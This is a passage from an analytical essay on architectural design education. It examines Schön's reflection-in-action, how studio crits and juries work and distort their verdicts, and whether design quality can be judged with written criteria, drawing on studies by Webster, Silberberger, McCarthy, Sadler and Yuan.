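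The transfer from drawing to building is the weakest part of Schön's evidence. Nobody built Petra's school, so neither she nor Quist could find out whether children would use the nooks. Malinin points out that students' projects generally have this limitation, and argues that designers need feedback from buildings in use before they will seriously question their own assumptions. Architects can get this feedback from post-occupancy evaluation, a study of how a building performs once people have moved in, but whether a firm does one depends on its culture. So an architect can practise for decades and still have little idea how closely their buildings match what they expected when drawing them.

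### Could Quist have failed?

Whether Quist's judgement was rigorous by Schön's own test depends on whether anything in the session could have gone against him. He accepted terraces that worked only "slightly" with the contours. He had not said beforehand how much fit he required, and any layout with three separate levels would probably work at least slightly with a hill.

Quist's judgement of the nooks was riskier, because their height depended on how far the ground fell. If it had fallen thirty feet instead of fifteen, each step would have been ten feet high and each classroom roof would have been level with the ground above it, leaving no child-sized nook. Quist might have noticed a row of roof terraces and liked those instead. Schön's scheme allows this, and a good designer would probably do it. But the more outcomes a designer is prepared to like, the less his approval means. The gate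 was a stricter test, because a gate with unequal diagonals is not square, whether or not Schön likes it.

Quist's fluency makes the problem worse. He quickly recognised the only clear failure in the session, but it was Petra's, and noticing that a student's layout doesn't fit a hill is much easier than giving up a layout of one's own.

Ullmark (2011), an architect, gives a more encouraging account of ordinary practice in *Research and Design Practice*. Ullmark describes working with "formats", familiar arrangements such as the basilica that an architect can stretch to suit a new site. The architect picks one almost immediately, and it often works surprisingly well at first. As detailed requirements accumulate, the format begins to lose its shape and the architect has to abandon it and try another, sometimes so late that it frustrates clients who want the design settled. An architect who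 scraps a scheme at that stage was clearly still willing to find that it had failed, since keeping it would have been easier. But Ullmark is describing personal practice and doesn't say how often architects keep a format they ought to drop.

Ullmark also doubts that reflection by itself makes people more critical, since people tend to look for confirmation. Ullmark quotes the feminist scholar Donna Haraway's suspicion that reflexivity "only displaces the same elsewhere". Schön advised practitioners to look for whatever departs from their expectations. Ullmark agrees that this helps but complains that Schön said little about how to gain critical distance in the first place. Ullmark suggests introducing something unfamiliar, such as role play or deliberate provocation.

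Experience may make that distance harder to gain. Schön warned that specialists, who meet the same kinds of case repeatedly, become harder to surprise and can fall into "patterns of error". A designer who is seldom surprised may be predicting well or may have stopped noticing. The two can feel the same to the designer, so somebody has to check the predictions against something other than that feeling.

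### Criticisms of the theory

Michael Eraut, who studied how professionals learn, questioned whether reflection-in-action is a coherent idea. He argued that people who must act in seconds have little time to reflect, and that people who do have time have usually stopped acting. Yanow and Tsoukas (2009), in *What is Reflection-In-Action?*, share some of this doubt. They note that Schön used building a gate as an example of thinking in the midst of action, but that he calmly thought the problem through while the work was at a standstill.

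Schön can best answer Eraut's objection in design, because the drawing doesn't change while the designer thinks. Schön's "action-present" lasts as long as action can still affect the outcome, which for a building may be months. Malinin suggests limiting reflection-in-action to the moments when a designer steps back. An architect at the Office for Metropolitan Architecture, a Dutch firm, told the researcher Albena Yaneva that when cutting foam models "you stop thinking", until something interesting appears and you look at it. On Malinin's reading, the cutting is knowing-in-action and the look is reflection-in-action. This distinction works for the foam models, but Eraut's objection still applies to a nurse in an emergency.

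The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss, because if almost any thought during a project counts as reflection-in-action, the claim that good designers reflect in action can hardly be false. In *Reflection-in-Action and Reflection-on-Action* (1989), Munby replies that some people who use Schön's work have misinterpreted his two concepts of reflection, and that reframing is the more important idea. That defence helps, because an observer can often point to the moment when someone replaces one problem with another, as Quist did.

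Yanow and Tsoukas also think that Schön oversimplified surprise by treating it as a single kind of mental event. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they distinguish surprises by how much they disrupt what a person is doing. Someone who reaches for their glasses on the coffee table and doesn't find them will look on the kitchen table without a thought. If the glasses aren't there either, they start to search deliberately. In a total breakdown, people have to think explicitly about what they have been doing. This distinction makes Schön's theory more useful because it suggests how judgement comes to confirm itself. The children who put the weighted block back at its centre more carefully were treating a failed theory as if it were a slip of the hand. Following Schön's table, they would reject their theory, but only if they first recognised that it had failed.

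Yanow and Tsoukas also criticise Schön for leaving undeveloped how practitioners learn what counts as good work by taking part in a community. This partly answers the charge that Quist invented his own standard, since his "slightly" may reflect what architects generally accept on a steep site. But Yanow and Tsoukas, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, also hold that newcomers must accept the authority of a practice's standards and its acknowledged masters before they can join it. Although they allow that practitioners debate and change these standards, agreement among people who all had to accept the same masters is weak evidence that the masters are right.

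Research on the mind supports Schön's account of how designers notice errors more than his account of how they choose standards. Malinin compares Schön's concepts with the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to perceive and gives priority to whatever doesn't match. If this is correct, designers are well equipped to notice the unexpected effects of a move, and sketching helps them by making those effects visible. But according to the theory, expectations also shape what people attend to, so it explains equally well how a designer could miss a problem. And a designer who notices an unexpected gallery in a plan for a school still has to decide whether the school should have one.

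In *Architectural Education after Schön* (2008), Webster objects that Schön presented architectural knowledge as unproblematic, although architects dispute it. On Webster's reading, Petra only has to become like Quist, "white, male and middle class", and gets little room to make her own choices. Webster says the aim is less to discredit Schön than to show what other theories of learning could add. A related charge is that Schön overlooked socialisation. Raven (2025), in a thesis on reflective practice in design education, answers it by pointing to Schön's attention to studio culture.

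Schön could also reply that he was describing how designers judge, and that architects with quite different tastes might go through the same process. This is a fair defence of his description, but it limits what he can claim about rigour. By experimenting carefully, each architect can learn whether a move achieves what they value, but not whether their values are better than another architect's.

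Somebody else might at least challenge those values by speaking up. Malinin cites Inger Mewburn's argument that Schön ignored moments when Petra questioned Quist's methods. Malinin thinks Schön therefore missed a chance to study how a novice's doubts can help an expert break the narrow habits that come with specialisation.

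## What happens in a crit, and what distorts its verdict?

Petra could question Quist because they were talking over an unfinished drawing. A student at a final jury presents finished sheets to an audience and has much less reason to mention a doubt, even though some of the critics may have given the same student desk crits a few weeks earlier.

### How critics talk about a design

Critics explain themselves in both words and drawings. Yazıcı and Doğan, who study how teachers and students talk throughout a studio project, cite Uluoğlu's argument that the two complement each other. Quist used both with Petra when he asked her for facts, pointed at what was wrong, redrew her plan and cited a precedent.

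A critic may do several of these things together. Suppose a critic runs a finger along a corridor on the plan, says it will be dark, mentions a library with good rooflights and sketches a rooflight. A student who writes down only "corridor, library, rooflight" loses the reason the critic mentioned the library. At Liverpool John Moores University, a classmate takes the notes because the student being reviewed can't listen, answer and write at once. *Understanding Students' Views of the Crit Assessment* (2015) reports on focus groups with thirty undergraduates there, some of whom complained that the note-takers had just written "odd words". First-years also worried that the note-taker might not have understood the teacher.

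*Critiquing Critiques* (2008) sorts the feedback in design crits into types and compares how often each occurs at different levels, from novice to expert studios. Counts like these describe critics' habits but can't show which remarks improved a design. Yazıcı and Doğan point out that studies of studio talk have mostly looked at brief exchanges between a teacher and a student, although a project develops over a much longer period. A remark about a staircase, for example, might have no effect that week but change the whole plan a month later.

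Public reviews follow a stricter pattern than desk crits. *Public Crits in Architectural Design Education* (Silberberger, 2020) describes an ethnography of five European schools: ETH Zurich, the Technical University of Munich, the University of Stuttgart, the Architectural Association in London and KADK in Copenhagen. Silberberger and a doctoral student, Kim Helmersen, followed three or four studio courses at each school for a semester. They watched a few desk crits but concentrated on interim and final reviews, sometimes sitting silently and sometimes joining the panel.

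In most of the public reviews, the student gave a well-prepared presentation and the critics then delivered a well-phrased verdict. Silberberger compares the presentation to a sales pitch. Students did what they could to hide the flaws in their designs, and they hid their difficulty in fixing them. The verdict might combine architectural history and theory, buildings the student should look at, vague alternatives, and practical objections about structure, fire protection or building law.

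These remarks call for different responses. If an escape stair breaks the fire regulations, the student has to change it, but a comparison with a Finnish church could be a suggestion, a compliment or a digression. At a desk crit the student can ask which. In the public reviews, students hardly ever asked questions over a whole day and never challenged a teacher's argument.

Silberberger doesn't count the questions, and accepts that the sample is not statistically representative. But the two researchers had picked the most promising studios in each school's catalogue, looking for rigour and inventiveness. If conversation was this one-sided in those studios, it was probably no better in ordinary ones. It had apparently been even more one-sided in the past. A professor told Silberberger that at interim crits in Zurich in the late 2000s, even the teaching assistants could speak only to offer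 people coffee.

Timing also matters. The instructor in Ravenna who drew all over Conti's prints left Conti a sheet of alternatives to try. A final jury comes after the deadline, so a critic can recommend turning the building around without anyone having to test whether that would work.

### A year of juries at one school

Webster compared what critics and students did in juries with what they said about the juries in private. She watched three juries in each of the first, third and sixth years of the course at her British school, and interviewed three students from each jury before and after it. She also interviewed critics right after the juries. First-year panels had two teachers from the school, and third- and sixth-year panels added an outside critic, but all the critics were from architecture.

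Half of the 27 students Webster interviewed had worked all night before their jury, and all had worked more than twelve hours a day in the preceding week. The critics told her they were there to support learning through reflective dialogue, not to judge students or direct them, but in the juries she generally saw the reverse. None of the critics had ever questioned whether the jury did what they thought it did.

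How critics behaved depended heavily on the student. About a fifth of each group could, in Webster's phrase, "play the game". These students had knowledge and drawing skill, as well as the right vocabulary, manner and taste. Critics treated them as colleagues and spent a long time helping them bring their drawings closer to their ideas. Many critics interrupted the weakest students' presentations and used words such as "rubbish" and "incompetent". One critic corrected a third-year student's drawings with a red pen.

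Three of the nine critics Webster observed explicitly helped the weakest students by asking questions to find out what had gone wrong, suggesting definite remedies and encouraging them. These critics tended to be academics who had studied how students learn. Other critics told her afterwards that they came mainly for the conversation about architecture, and their unofficial view was that weak students should not be studying it. The panel's mood also affected the feedback. In three of the nine juries, everyone outside the top fifth received very negative comments.

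Seven of the students Webster interviewed said their jury had motivated them, and twelve said it had demotivated them. Most students who were treated harshly neither argued nor asked for help. They appeared to agree, hoping "to get it over with", and later told Webster they had not understood what the critics were talking about. Some of them got through the course by following their teacher's instructions from week to week, which they admitted they didn't really understand either.

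Able students were strategic too, adopting the approach of whoever was teaching them that term even where they didn't wholly believe in it. They hoped eventually to build their own approach from the best parts of several teachers'. This could go wrong if a visiting critic disliked the teacher's approach. Open argument was very rare. One third-year student defended her design by appealing to feng shui, and a critic called it "mystical mumbo jumbo" with no relevance to Western architecture. Webster remarks that another school or studio might have praised the same idea.

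Webster's study is small, and her theoretical framework encouraged her to look for power. The framework comes from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who wrote about how institutions shape people by observing and examining them. She alone decided which critics counted as supportive. Still, she reports the cases that don't fit a simple story of domineering critics. Her interviews also revealed whether students nodded because the criticism made sense or because they wanted to sit down, which a video of the jury would not have shown.

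Webster's study is better evidence about teaching than about whether the critics' verdicts are right. A harsh critic may still be right that a project is poor, and she didn't compare the critics' opinions with an independent judgement of the same work. It is also unclear why the top fifth impressed the critics. Students who draw well and talk like architects may have designed better buildings, or the critics may have favoured them for the way they talked.

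### What students learn from juries

Kathryn Anthony, who teaches architecture at the University of Illinois, carried out a much larger study, which she drew on for her book *Design Juries on Trial* (1991). In *Rethinking the Crit*, Anthony (2023) says the research involved over 900 people across seven years. She observed and filmed juries, collected students' diaries, and interviewed and surveyed students, teachers and award-winning architects. According to Anthony, the book led the body that accredits North American architecture schools to make studio culture one of its criteria.

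Later work, including McCarthy's *Redesigning the Design Crit* (2011), often cites Anthony's finding that 63 per cent of the students she interviewed didn't think they had learned much from the comments they had just heard. Interviewing them so soon probably raised the figure, because a student who has been up all night may understand a comment only after some sleep. Anthony also found that many students couldn't remember the projects presented just before and after their own, because they were exhausted or worrying about how they would do. Schools often justify the public jury by saying that students learn from each other's reviews, but these students probably learned little from the two they were most likely to attend.

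Salama and El-Attar asked 38 students at a Saudi university what they had learned from juries. The students could choose any number of items from a list. For final juries, most chose verbal presentation skills. For interim juries, the most common answer was the criticism and assessment of projects. The same students answered about both, so the difference probably has something to do with the type of jury. Some added that they had learned to "play with words" to impress the jurors, or that the layout of the presentation mattered more than any other skill.

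The two researchers held these sessions because students had complained about juries, so the group may have been more critical than most. It is also reasonable for architects to learn to present their work, though a jury may not be the best place to learn it. One first-year student in Liverpool thought crits would be good practice for talking to clients. A third-year who had shown work to clients said you sit down with them and talk it through, and don't pin anything up.

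Salama and El-Attar also report a 1999 survey of 209 students at four universities in Cairo, conducted by a team of students from another university. About 72 per cent believed that impressive presentation strongly affected the final grade whatever the quality of the ideas, and more than 90 per cent believed the same of personal impressions. Meeting the requirements of the brief had a high impact according to 43 per cent. A jury could reward a project both for containing the right number of rooms and for being beautifully drawn, so the beliefs about presentation and the brief don't contradict each other, though Salama and El-Attar find the combination odd.

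These are students' beliefs about what influences jurors, and they could be wrong. Many Egyptian schools still judged most projects behind closed doors, so the students had little chance to find out. But even a false belief can change how someone prepares, because a student who thinks that drawings win marks will spend the last three days on drawings.

### Why students hide their doubts

A student usually knows the weak points of a project better than the critics, who may be seeing it for the first time. Suppose a student realises that the reading room in her library design will overheat in the afternoon sun. At a desk crit she would probably mention it, because her teacher might know how to shade the window. At the final jury it is too late to change the drawings. If she mentions the problem, the critics will discuss it, and if she doesn't, they may never notice. So she shows the room in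 the morning, and a critic who hasn't noticed the problem praises the light.

The critic in this example judged honestly, but on evidence that the student selected, so the jury's opinion of the library is too high and the student missed the advice she most needed. She also learned that showing the room in the morning works. Next time she may prepare for the jury much earlier, by choosing a design that is easy to present or that she knows a particular critic will like.

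Grades presumably strengthen students' incentive to hide confusion, but students have it even when they aren't graded. The juries Webster watched gave no grade, yet students still hid their confusion and tried to look as confident as possible. When she asked nine of them to rank the purposes of the jury, all nine put judgement of their individual performance first. So a school that wants students to admit doubts probably has to do more than stop grading juries.

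Students are more likely to prepare for a critic's taste if they don't know what else the critic will judge. In Liverpool, even third-years said they didn't know what teachers assessed them on. The school had written criteria, but many students first saw them on the assessment sheet they got back with comments at the end of the module. Three-quarters of the Saudi students said priorities changed between the semester's teaching and the jury. *Student and tutor perceptions of the pedagogical potential and challenges* (2022), by researchers in Istanbul, reports that transparent criteria made students less concerned about their grades, and that the hierarchy between jurors and students hindered constructive feedback.

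Few students seem to copy their teachers outright. In the Cairo survey, about 12 per cent said they designed mainly to match their teachers' style and interests, while 74 per cent said they tried to combine those with their own understanding of the problem. Copying is also difficult when critics disagree. A second-year in Liverpool described "pin-balling around" between teachers who each gave a completely different direction, and others said one teacher had criticised them for following another's advice. These students could please a particular critic if they knew who was coming, but they couldn't prepare for all of them.

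Critics may also be performing for each other. More than half of the Saudi students described the discussion among jurors as competitive, and only 16 per cent as harmonious. Salama and El-Attar describe jurors who use a student's project to criticise a colleague. They also recount a 1993 Harvard round table where teachers agreed that juries should develop ideas instead of judging students. One participant recalled a fascinating discussion between jurors during which "the students didn't know what the hell was going on". When two critics argue over a student's plan, she can't easily tell how much of the argument is about the plan.

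There is good evidence that students conceal things at juries, since Silberberger saw them do it and Webster's interviewees admitted it. It is much less certain how far this changes the verdict, because none of these researchers showed the same project to two panels and declared its flaws to only one. An experienced critic may see the west-facing window immediately, whatever time of day the drawing shows. Presentation is also relevant to quality, because a student who can't explain how people get from the entrance to the lecture hall may not have worked it out. A jury misjudges the work when a student explains a bad plan very well or a good one badly, but nobody in these studies measured how often that happens.

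### Why students still want crits

Students who complain about crits rarely ask schools to abolish them. In the Cairo survey, 92 per cent preferred receiving feedback and defending their projects to just getting a grade. The Liverpool students unanimously preferred presenting their work themselves to submitting a brochure or letting teachers review it without them. They criticised their teachers a lot, but they liked having outside architects on the panel, whose comments seemed to come from the real world.

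The most recent of these studies, *Design Students' Perception of the Benefits and Perils of the Studio Review* (2026), is a pilot survey that collected written comments from 73 students in five disciplines, from architecture to graphic design, at an American design school. The students valued hearing varied opinions from outside practitioners, practicing their presentations and comparing their progress with their classmates'. They also found the final review stressful, and didn't always know how to handle conflicting comments or how teachers would use the reviewers' remarks in grading. More than half had been through five or fewer reviews, so these are mostly the opinions of beginners. Students in Liverpool had described much the same difficulties years earlier.

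Some students want criticism to be a little harsh. In one of McCarthy's focus groups in New Zealand, second-year interior architecture students said that teachers were harsher than classmates and that this was good for them, whereas friends would only say that the work looked cool. One student said that people push themselves because of the "absolutely embarrassing moment" they expect at the crit.

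This is a serious point in favour of the jury, because a deadline in front of an audience does get work finished. But fear during the jury may have a different effect from fear before it. In McCarthy's survey, 45 per cent of students described themselves as nervous, frightened or intimidated in an ordinary crit, and they were less likely to say they had received good feedback than students who felt interested and engaged. Nerves may have stopped them from taking the feedback in. Their projects may also have been weaker and the critics less helpful to them, as Webster's observations would suggest.

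Students seem to get more from interim reviews than from final crits, though interim reviews keep the audience and some of the pressure. All the second- and third-year students in the Liverpool groups preferred interim reviews. They felt less stressed and more able to discuss the project instead of defending it. Anthony's earlier research also found that students learned more from interim juries. One reason to prefer feedback during the semester, given in the American pilot survey, is that students can no longer apply comments from a final review to the project.

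The interim reviews described in the Liverpool interviews are ungraded and leave time to change the design, so the interviews can't show which of these makes them work better. Webster's final juries were also ungraded, but students still concealed their doubts. That comparison is between two schools, but it suggests that the remaining time matters. For example, the student with the overheating library has a much better reason to mention the sun while she can still move the window.

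### Redesigned crits

Webster thought schools should stop holding a jury at the end of every project. When she asked teachers and students at her school for alternatives, they suggested exhibitions to celebrate the end of a project, days of tutorials from clients and technical experts, and small groups in which students would review each other's work against explicit criteria. Her article appeared before the school had tried any of these, so it gives no results.

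Silberberger saw several smaller changes in use. One studio replaced the display walls with a large round table. Elsewhere, each student joined the jury to comment on a classmate's project, or presented a classmate's work in place of its designer. One professor asked students to bring two or three questions about critical aspects of their design, which makes the presentation less like a sales pitch and closer to a desk crit. When every student has to name a difficulty, admitting one no longer makes a student look worse than the others.

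Silberberger's argument for involving students in judging work draws on Horst Rittel, a design theorist who divided designing into three processes: understanding the context, producing possible solutions and assessing them. Rittel held that each process depends on the other two. If that is right, students who have their work judged but never judge work themselves miss practice in part of designing, and a crit is an obvious place to supervise that practice. Silberberger offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't test whether students who judge more also design better.

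Anthony recommends keeping some features of the online reviews that schools held during the pandemic. Students could see drawings close up on their screens. They also took part in everybody's review when teachers required them to write critiques of each other's projects in the chat and then called on them to discuss their comments. Former students in Dublin have also spoken well of a round-table format. One recalled that in the old crits a panel of six might argue among themselves for ten minutes before the student could speak. Anthony reports these opinions in an article recommending a book to which she contributed a chapter, and she does not compare what students learned in each format.

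McCarthy ran a more systematic trial at Victoria University of Wellington. She tried five new formats in different classes, held focus groups, and then surveyed students online about the ordinary crit and four of the new ones.

| Format | What happens | Students who answered | Called the time productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional crit | A student presents to critics in front of the class | 146 | 56% |
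| Performance review | Staff mark the work beside the student in a 15-minute session, using criteria handed out beforehand | 27 | 67% |
| Judging panel | Groups of students present classmates' projects and choose the best in categories such as planning | 44 | 73% |
| Open marking session | Staff mark unnamed work aloud while the class listens | 34 | 57% |
| Speed crit | Pairs of students have 30 seconds each to explain a project and get feedback, then change partners | 18 | 94% |

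The speed crit did best. Students found it productive, and 78 per cent of those who tried it also felt interested and engaged. McCarthy compared the same students' answers about the speed crit and the ordinary crit, and the difference in how productive they found them was statistically significant. Students in the focus group liked hearing from many people, and said it broke down the social hierarchy in the class. But the group was so small that 94 per cent means everybody except one person, and thirty seconds is too short to discover a problem such as a reading room that will overheat.

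Students seemed to learn more specific things from the other formats. They said the performance review helped them most with improving their design, and 80 per cent of those in the open marking session said it gave them insight into how staff marked. The judging panel was the best format for learning to criticise designs, although some students thought it wasn't serious enough.

McCarthy concludes that the new formats performed as well as the traditional crit or better, but the trial can't establish that. The fifth format, in which students commented on each other's work through a blog, went badly. Students couldn't see the drawings properly on a screen, and the exercise turned into a game in which they rushed their comments. McCarthy left it out of the survey, which therefore compared only the formats that remained after the focus groups. With samples this small, failing to find a significant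 difference doesn't show that two formats are equally good. McCarthy also acknowledges that the novelty of the formats may have affected the answers. Only 29 per cent of the students she invited took part in the survey.

A larger gap is that McCarthy measured only students' opinions. She didn't ask the staff, test what students had learned or compare the quality of their later work. This matters most for the judging panel and the open marking session, which might make the verdict more accurate by separating a project from its designer's performance. A student on the panel has little reason to hide the flaws in somebody else's library, and staff who mark unnamed drawings can't respond to a confident voice. But drawings can still conceal a west-facing window, and a classmate who presents the project may not know that the window is a problem.

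## Is it really judgement without criteria?

Someone who says a jury judges without criteria could mean four things. Perhaps the critics have no standards, and a critic who condemns a corridor is only reporting a dislike. Perhaps they have standards but can't put them into words. Perhaps they can state a standard, but only after seeing the work it applies to. Or perhaps they could write down all their standards in advance, but adding up the scores on each one would not give the right verdict on the whole.

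People often confuse the claim that critics have no standards with the claim that critics find their standards as they look. In the first case, a school can't teach or check the critics' judgement, but in the second it can at least ask them to write down their reasons afterwards.

The evidence from design indicates that critics do have standards. Schön's design domains show that Quist had several. There is good evidence that critics discover further standards in the work itself, and a reasonable argument that scores for the parts can misrepresent the whole. It is much harder to establish that some standards cannot be put into words.

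### What a critic's reason does

Kant held that rules can't settle whether a poem is beautiful. He wrote that if a poem displeased him, he would stop his ears to any critic who proved that it obeyed the rules. *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments in Critical Theories* (Avcı, 2022) describes how two American philosophers, Arnold Isenberg and Monroe Beardsley, took up the problem in the twentieth century. They disagreed about the purpose of the reasons critics give for their verdicts.

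A real remark makes their answers easier to compare. *Almost an Expert* (Yuan, Luther and colleagues, 2016) collected written critiques of weather dashboards, screens that display forecasts, from a student design course. One reviewer wrote that the white grid on a student's screen caused "some focus issue", and that a darker grid would create "a more natural and polished look". The student rated this comment ten out of ten for helpfulness.

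Isenberg argued in 1949 that a critic gives a reason to direct attention to something in the work, not to supply a premise from which the verdict follows. A reviewer mentions the white grid to get the student to look at it, and the student then either sees that the lines distract from the forecast or doesn't. If the reason were a premise, the reviewer would need a general rule that white grids make designs worse, and nobody believes that. Isenberg's view fits Quist's session, where much of what he says directs Petra's attention to a place on the paper.

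Other remarks do work as premises. Another reviewer advised a student to put the current temperature where the eye goes first, because people read from left to right. The student could accept that reason without looking at the screen again. Isenberg's account therefore fits remarks about how a design looks better than remarks about how people will use it, and crits include many of both. Isenberg also claimed that no purely descriptive statement in criticism would make a person say beforehand that they will like the work more if the statement is true. Frank Sibley, a British philosopher, found this "highly questionable", and in architecture it is surely wrong, since most clients would be pleased to hear that every bedroom gets the morning sun.

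In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) made a more limited claim about words such as "graceful", "balanced" and "garish". He called these aesthetic terms because people need taste to apply them, by which he meant an ability to notice things rather than a set of preferences. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved. Its delicacy depends on features like these, but Sibley argued that no list of them, however long, guarantees that the vase is delicate rather than insipid. He contrasted these terms with "intelligent". Once someone has shown enough abilities, such as following complicated instructions, mastering facts and solving chess problems, nobody can deny that the word applies.

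"Polished", as the reviewer used it, is an aesthetic term. The reviewer could have specified the exact grey and width of the lines, and the screen might still have looked drab. The student would have to make the change and look. Sibley did allow that a description can rule out an aesthetic term, as a painting of only a few pale blue and pale grey bars on a fawn ground can't be garish. A written list can therefore be used more safely to exclude some faults than to guarantee success.

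Beardsley thought that critics' reasons could be general. According to Avcı, he rejected reasons that appeal to the artist's intentions or the viewer's feelings and kept only those about the work itself. He accepted that the same feature may be a merit in one work and a defect in another. Exact perspective is a merit in a Rembrandt etching, while its absence is a merit in a Cézanne still life. But he held that all such merits come under unity, complexity and intensity, three general merits that tend to make any work better. By this account, the reviewer had a general reason, because the white grid stood apart from the background and made the screen less unified, and disunity is a defect in a dashboard as well as in a play.

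Beardsley and Sibley disagree less than they seem to. "Unified" is the first word on Sibley's list of aesthetic terms, so somebody needs taste to see whether the dashboard is unified before Beardsley's principle can apply. In another paper, Sibley (2001) separates aesthetic judgements from verdicts, which are purely evaluative. Beardsley offers principles for getting from unity to a verdict, and Sibley denies that there are any for getting from grey lines to unity. A jury could accept both positions by writing "unity" in its brief and still relying on trained people to recognise it.

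Beardsley's three merits are also so broad that a determined critic could use them to defend almost anything, calling a muddled plan complex or a monotonous one unified. He justified them by the kind of experience that works of art can give, but a jury choosing a hospital design has other purposes, and can reasonably prefer a less intense building with a shorter walk to the operating theatre.

### Can a criterion be impossible to state?

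Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully put into words. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, uses the idea to argue that some criteria may be impossible to articulate even in principle. If critics have such criteria, a rubric can't include them. People acquire tacit knowledge through experience and pass it on by sharing experience with others who trust them.

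The remark about the grid fits this account, since "some focus issue" sounds like someone who saw a fault before being able to explain it. Yuan and colleagues observe that the student has to use their own knowledge to work out why a darker grid would look more polished. But the reviewer may have had a clear reason and not bothered to write it down, or may have been guessing. An observer can distinguish tacit knowledge from lucky guesses only by comparing many of a critic's hunches with what happened next.

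Criteria that nobody can state now may also become easier to state later. Sadler describes how assessors borrow a word, stretch its meaning or use a metaphor until a vague impression becomes a familiar concept. Sibley noticed the same thing in criticism, where "dynamic" and "balanced" began as metaphors and became standard vocabulary. So Petra may have had difficulty saying what was wrong with her shape only because she hadn't learned the words yet.

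Ranulph Glanville, who sat on crit panels in many schools, argues in *Assessing Creativity* (Askland, Ostwald and Williams, 2012) that peers can recognise quality but can't specify it as a list of sub-qualities. He reasons that each sub-quality would itself need defining, and so on without end. But the regress ends when someone reaches a thing they can measure. For example, "accessible" includes "has a ramp that is not too steep", and anybody can check a slope. Glanville's argument works better for grace because, if Sibley is right, no set of measurements would settle whether something is graceful.

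Glanville also recalls that panels almost always agreed about quality, whatever the critics' backgrounds. This suggests that the critics had standards, but the evidence is one critic's memory, and similar training could also explain the agreement.

### Good parts and a poor whole

Many universities now require teachers to grade essays and designs with a fixed list of criteria that students receive in advance. The teacher scores the work on each criterion, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Sadler argues that these schemes are indeterminate, meaning that the criteria and the rule for combining them can't yield the right grade for every work. Wording the criteria more clearly wouldn't solve this problem.

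Part of the trouble comes from adding marks together. Suppose three designs for the school on the slope receive marks out of ten for daylight, access and fit with the land. Each design totals 21, but other reasonable ways of combining the marks would separate them.

| Design | Daylight | Access | Fit with the land | Total | Rule: at least 5 on everything | Rule: at least 9 on something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
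| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | Pass | Fail |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | Fail | Pass |
| C | 9 | 6 | 6 | 21 | Pass | Pass |

Adding the marks lets a strength offset a weakness, so B's excellent daylight compensates for a design that takes no account of its hill. Sadler suggests that experienced assessors often judge by rules more like those in the last two columns, perhaps without knowing it, and may use different rules for different grades. If so, their overall judgement will sometimes contradict the total.

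Adding up scores for separate criteria also ignores how the criteria interact. A bold roof may suit a plain plan and overwhelm an intricate one, so a critic can't judge the roof and the plan separately. Even six criteria form fifteen pairs and forty-two larger combinations, which is more than any practical rubric could score.

Any usable list of criteria leaves most of them out. Published rubrics for essays usually have between six and twelve criteria, but Sadler had earlier collected more than fifty from such lists and could have added more. A particular work may be good because of a criterion that was left out. A marker who counts that criterion breaks an implicit promise to the students, but one who ignores it gives the work the wrong grade. Anyone grading Petra's school by the original brief would have had this problem with Quist's gallery.

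These faults explain how a work can do well on every criterion and still be mediocre. A school with bright classrooms, easy ramps and floors that follow the slope might earn eight out of ten for each, but its rooms may have no relation to one another and its corridors may lead past blank walls, which none of the criteria cover. Sadler reports that the opposite also happens, when a work that an assessor considers brilliant does not excel on some of the listed criteria.

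When the total looks wrong, many markers change the scores for the parts until the total matches their overall judgement, and they seldom tell students or colleagues. Sadler quotes a researcher who found that school English teachers trusted their overall impression over explicit criteria but felt they were being "transgressive". In the 1960s, writing teachers had already noticed that beginners decided the total first and then divided it among the categories. A completed rubric may therefore be an explanation written after the marker had decided, though a student will probably read it as how the marker decided.

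Agreement on a total mark can mislead too. If each of three criteria has a score from 0 to 10, there is only one way to reach 30 but 91 ways to reach 15. Two markers who both award 15 may disagree about every part of the design, and so give contradictory advice to a student who wants to improve it.

Sadler's case rests on reasoning and conversations with academics, not on a count of how often the two kinds of grade diverge. It also assumes that each work has a "true" grade, which Sadler concedes can be checked only by making further judgements. When a marker's overall impression contradicts the rubric, the error could be in the impression, and Sadler lists familiar reasons such as fatigue, liking the student, or having just read something brilliant. Research on expert judgement has also found that a simple formula sometimes does as well as experts or better, even when it weights every factor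 equally. Sadler replies that those studies had an outcome to check against, such as a later medical test, and that grading has none. This is true, but without such an outcome it is just as hard to show that the overall impression is more accurate.

Sadler acknowledges that the argument has limits. Some tasks have criteria that cover everything anyone cares about, such as whether a method works, how fast it is and whether it handles difficult cases. The objections to adding up scores also don't apply to a teacher who fills in a rubric, looks at the pattern of scores and then makes a separate judgement of the whole.

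### Critiques with and without a written list

Yuan and colleagues tested whether written criteria improve feedback. Fifteen students submitted weather dashboards, and the researchers hired 36 reviewers online. Twelve were experts, with both a design degree and professional experience, and the other 24 counted as novices. Half the conditions used what the researchers called a rubric, although it had no levels or points. It was a list of eight principles from the course's teachers, such as "Needs a clear visual hierarchy", plus an "Other" category. A reviewer with the list chose a principle, marked the relevant part of the screen and could add a comment. The students received about 41 critiques per design and rated each from one to ten for helpfulness. These are the average ratings, adjusted for the students' course grades and the reviewers' vocabulary:

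| Reviewers | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.76 | 6.69 |
| Experts | 6.79 | 7.00 |

The novices' improvement was statistically significant and the experts' was not. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the list helped novices more than experts, but their own test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.25). They also say that novices with the list did nearly as well as experts. The averages are close, but within the margin of error, experts without the list could still be better by almost 1.3 points, more than the novices gained from the list.

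A more serious problem is that the students saw the teachers' words in the critiques. When a reviewer picked a principle, its description appeared in the comment, and the principles closely matched the grading rubric for the assignment. Students may have given higher ratings partly because they were reading their own teachers' advice. The students also rated how helpful a comment seemed, which may differ from how much it improved the design.

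Yuan and colleagues examined the comments that students rated nine or ten, 37 from experts without the list and 15 from novices with it. About half of the experts' comments contained a strong justification, compared with about a fifth of the novices'. One expert suggested showing actual dates instead of "3 weeks" so that the user would have less to work out. Experts can therefore often state their reasons without a list to prompt them, which counts against the idea that their judgement is mostly tacit. However, students may have rated these comments highly because the reasons were clear. One student complained that some reviewers loved the colours and others hated them, and wanted more justification.

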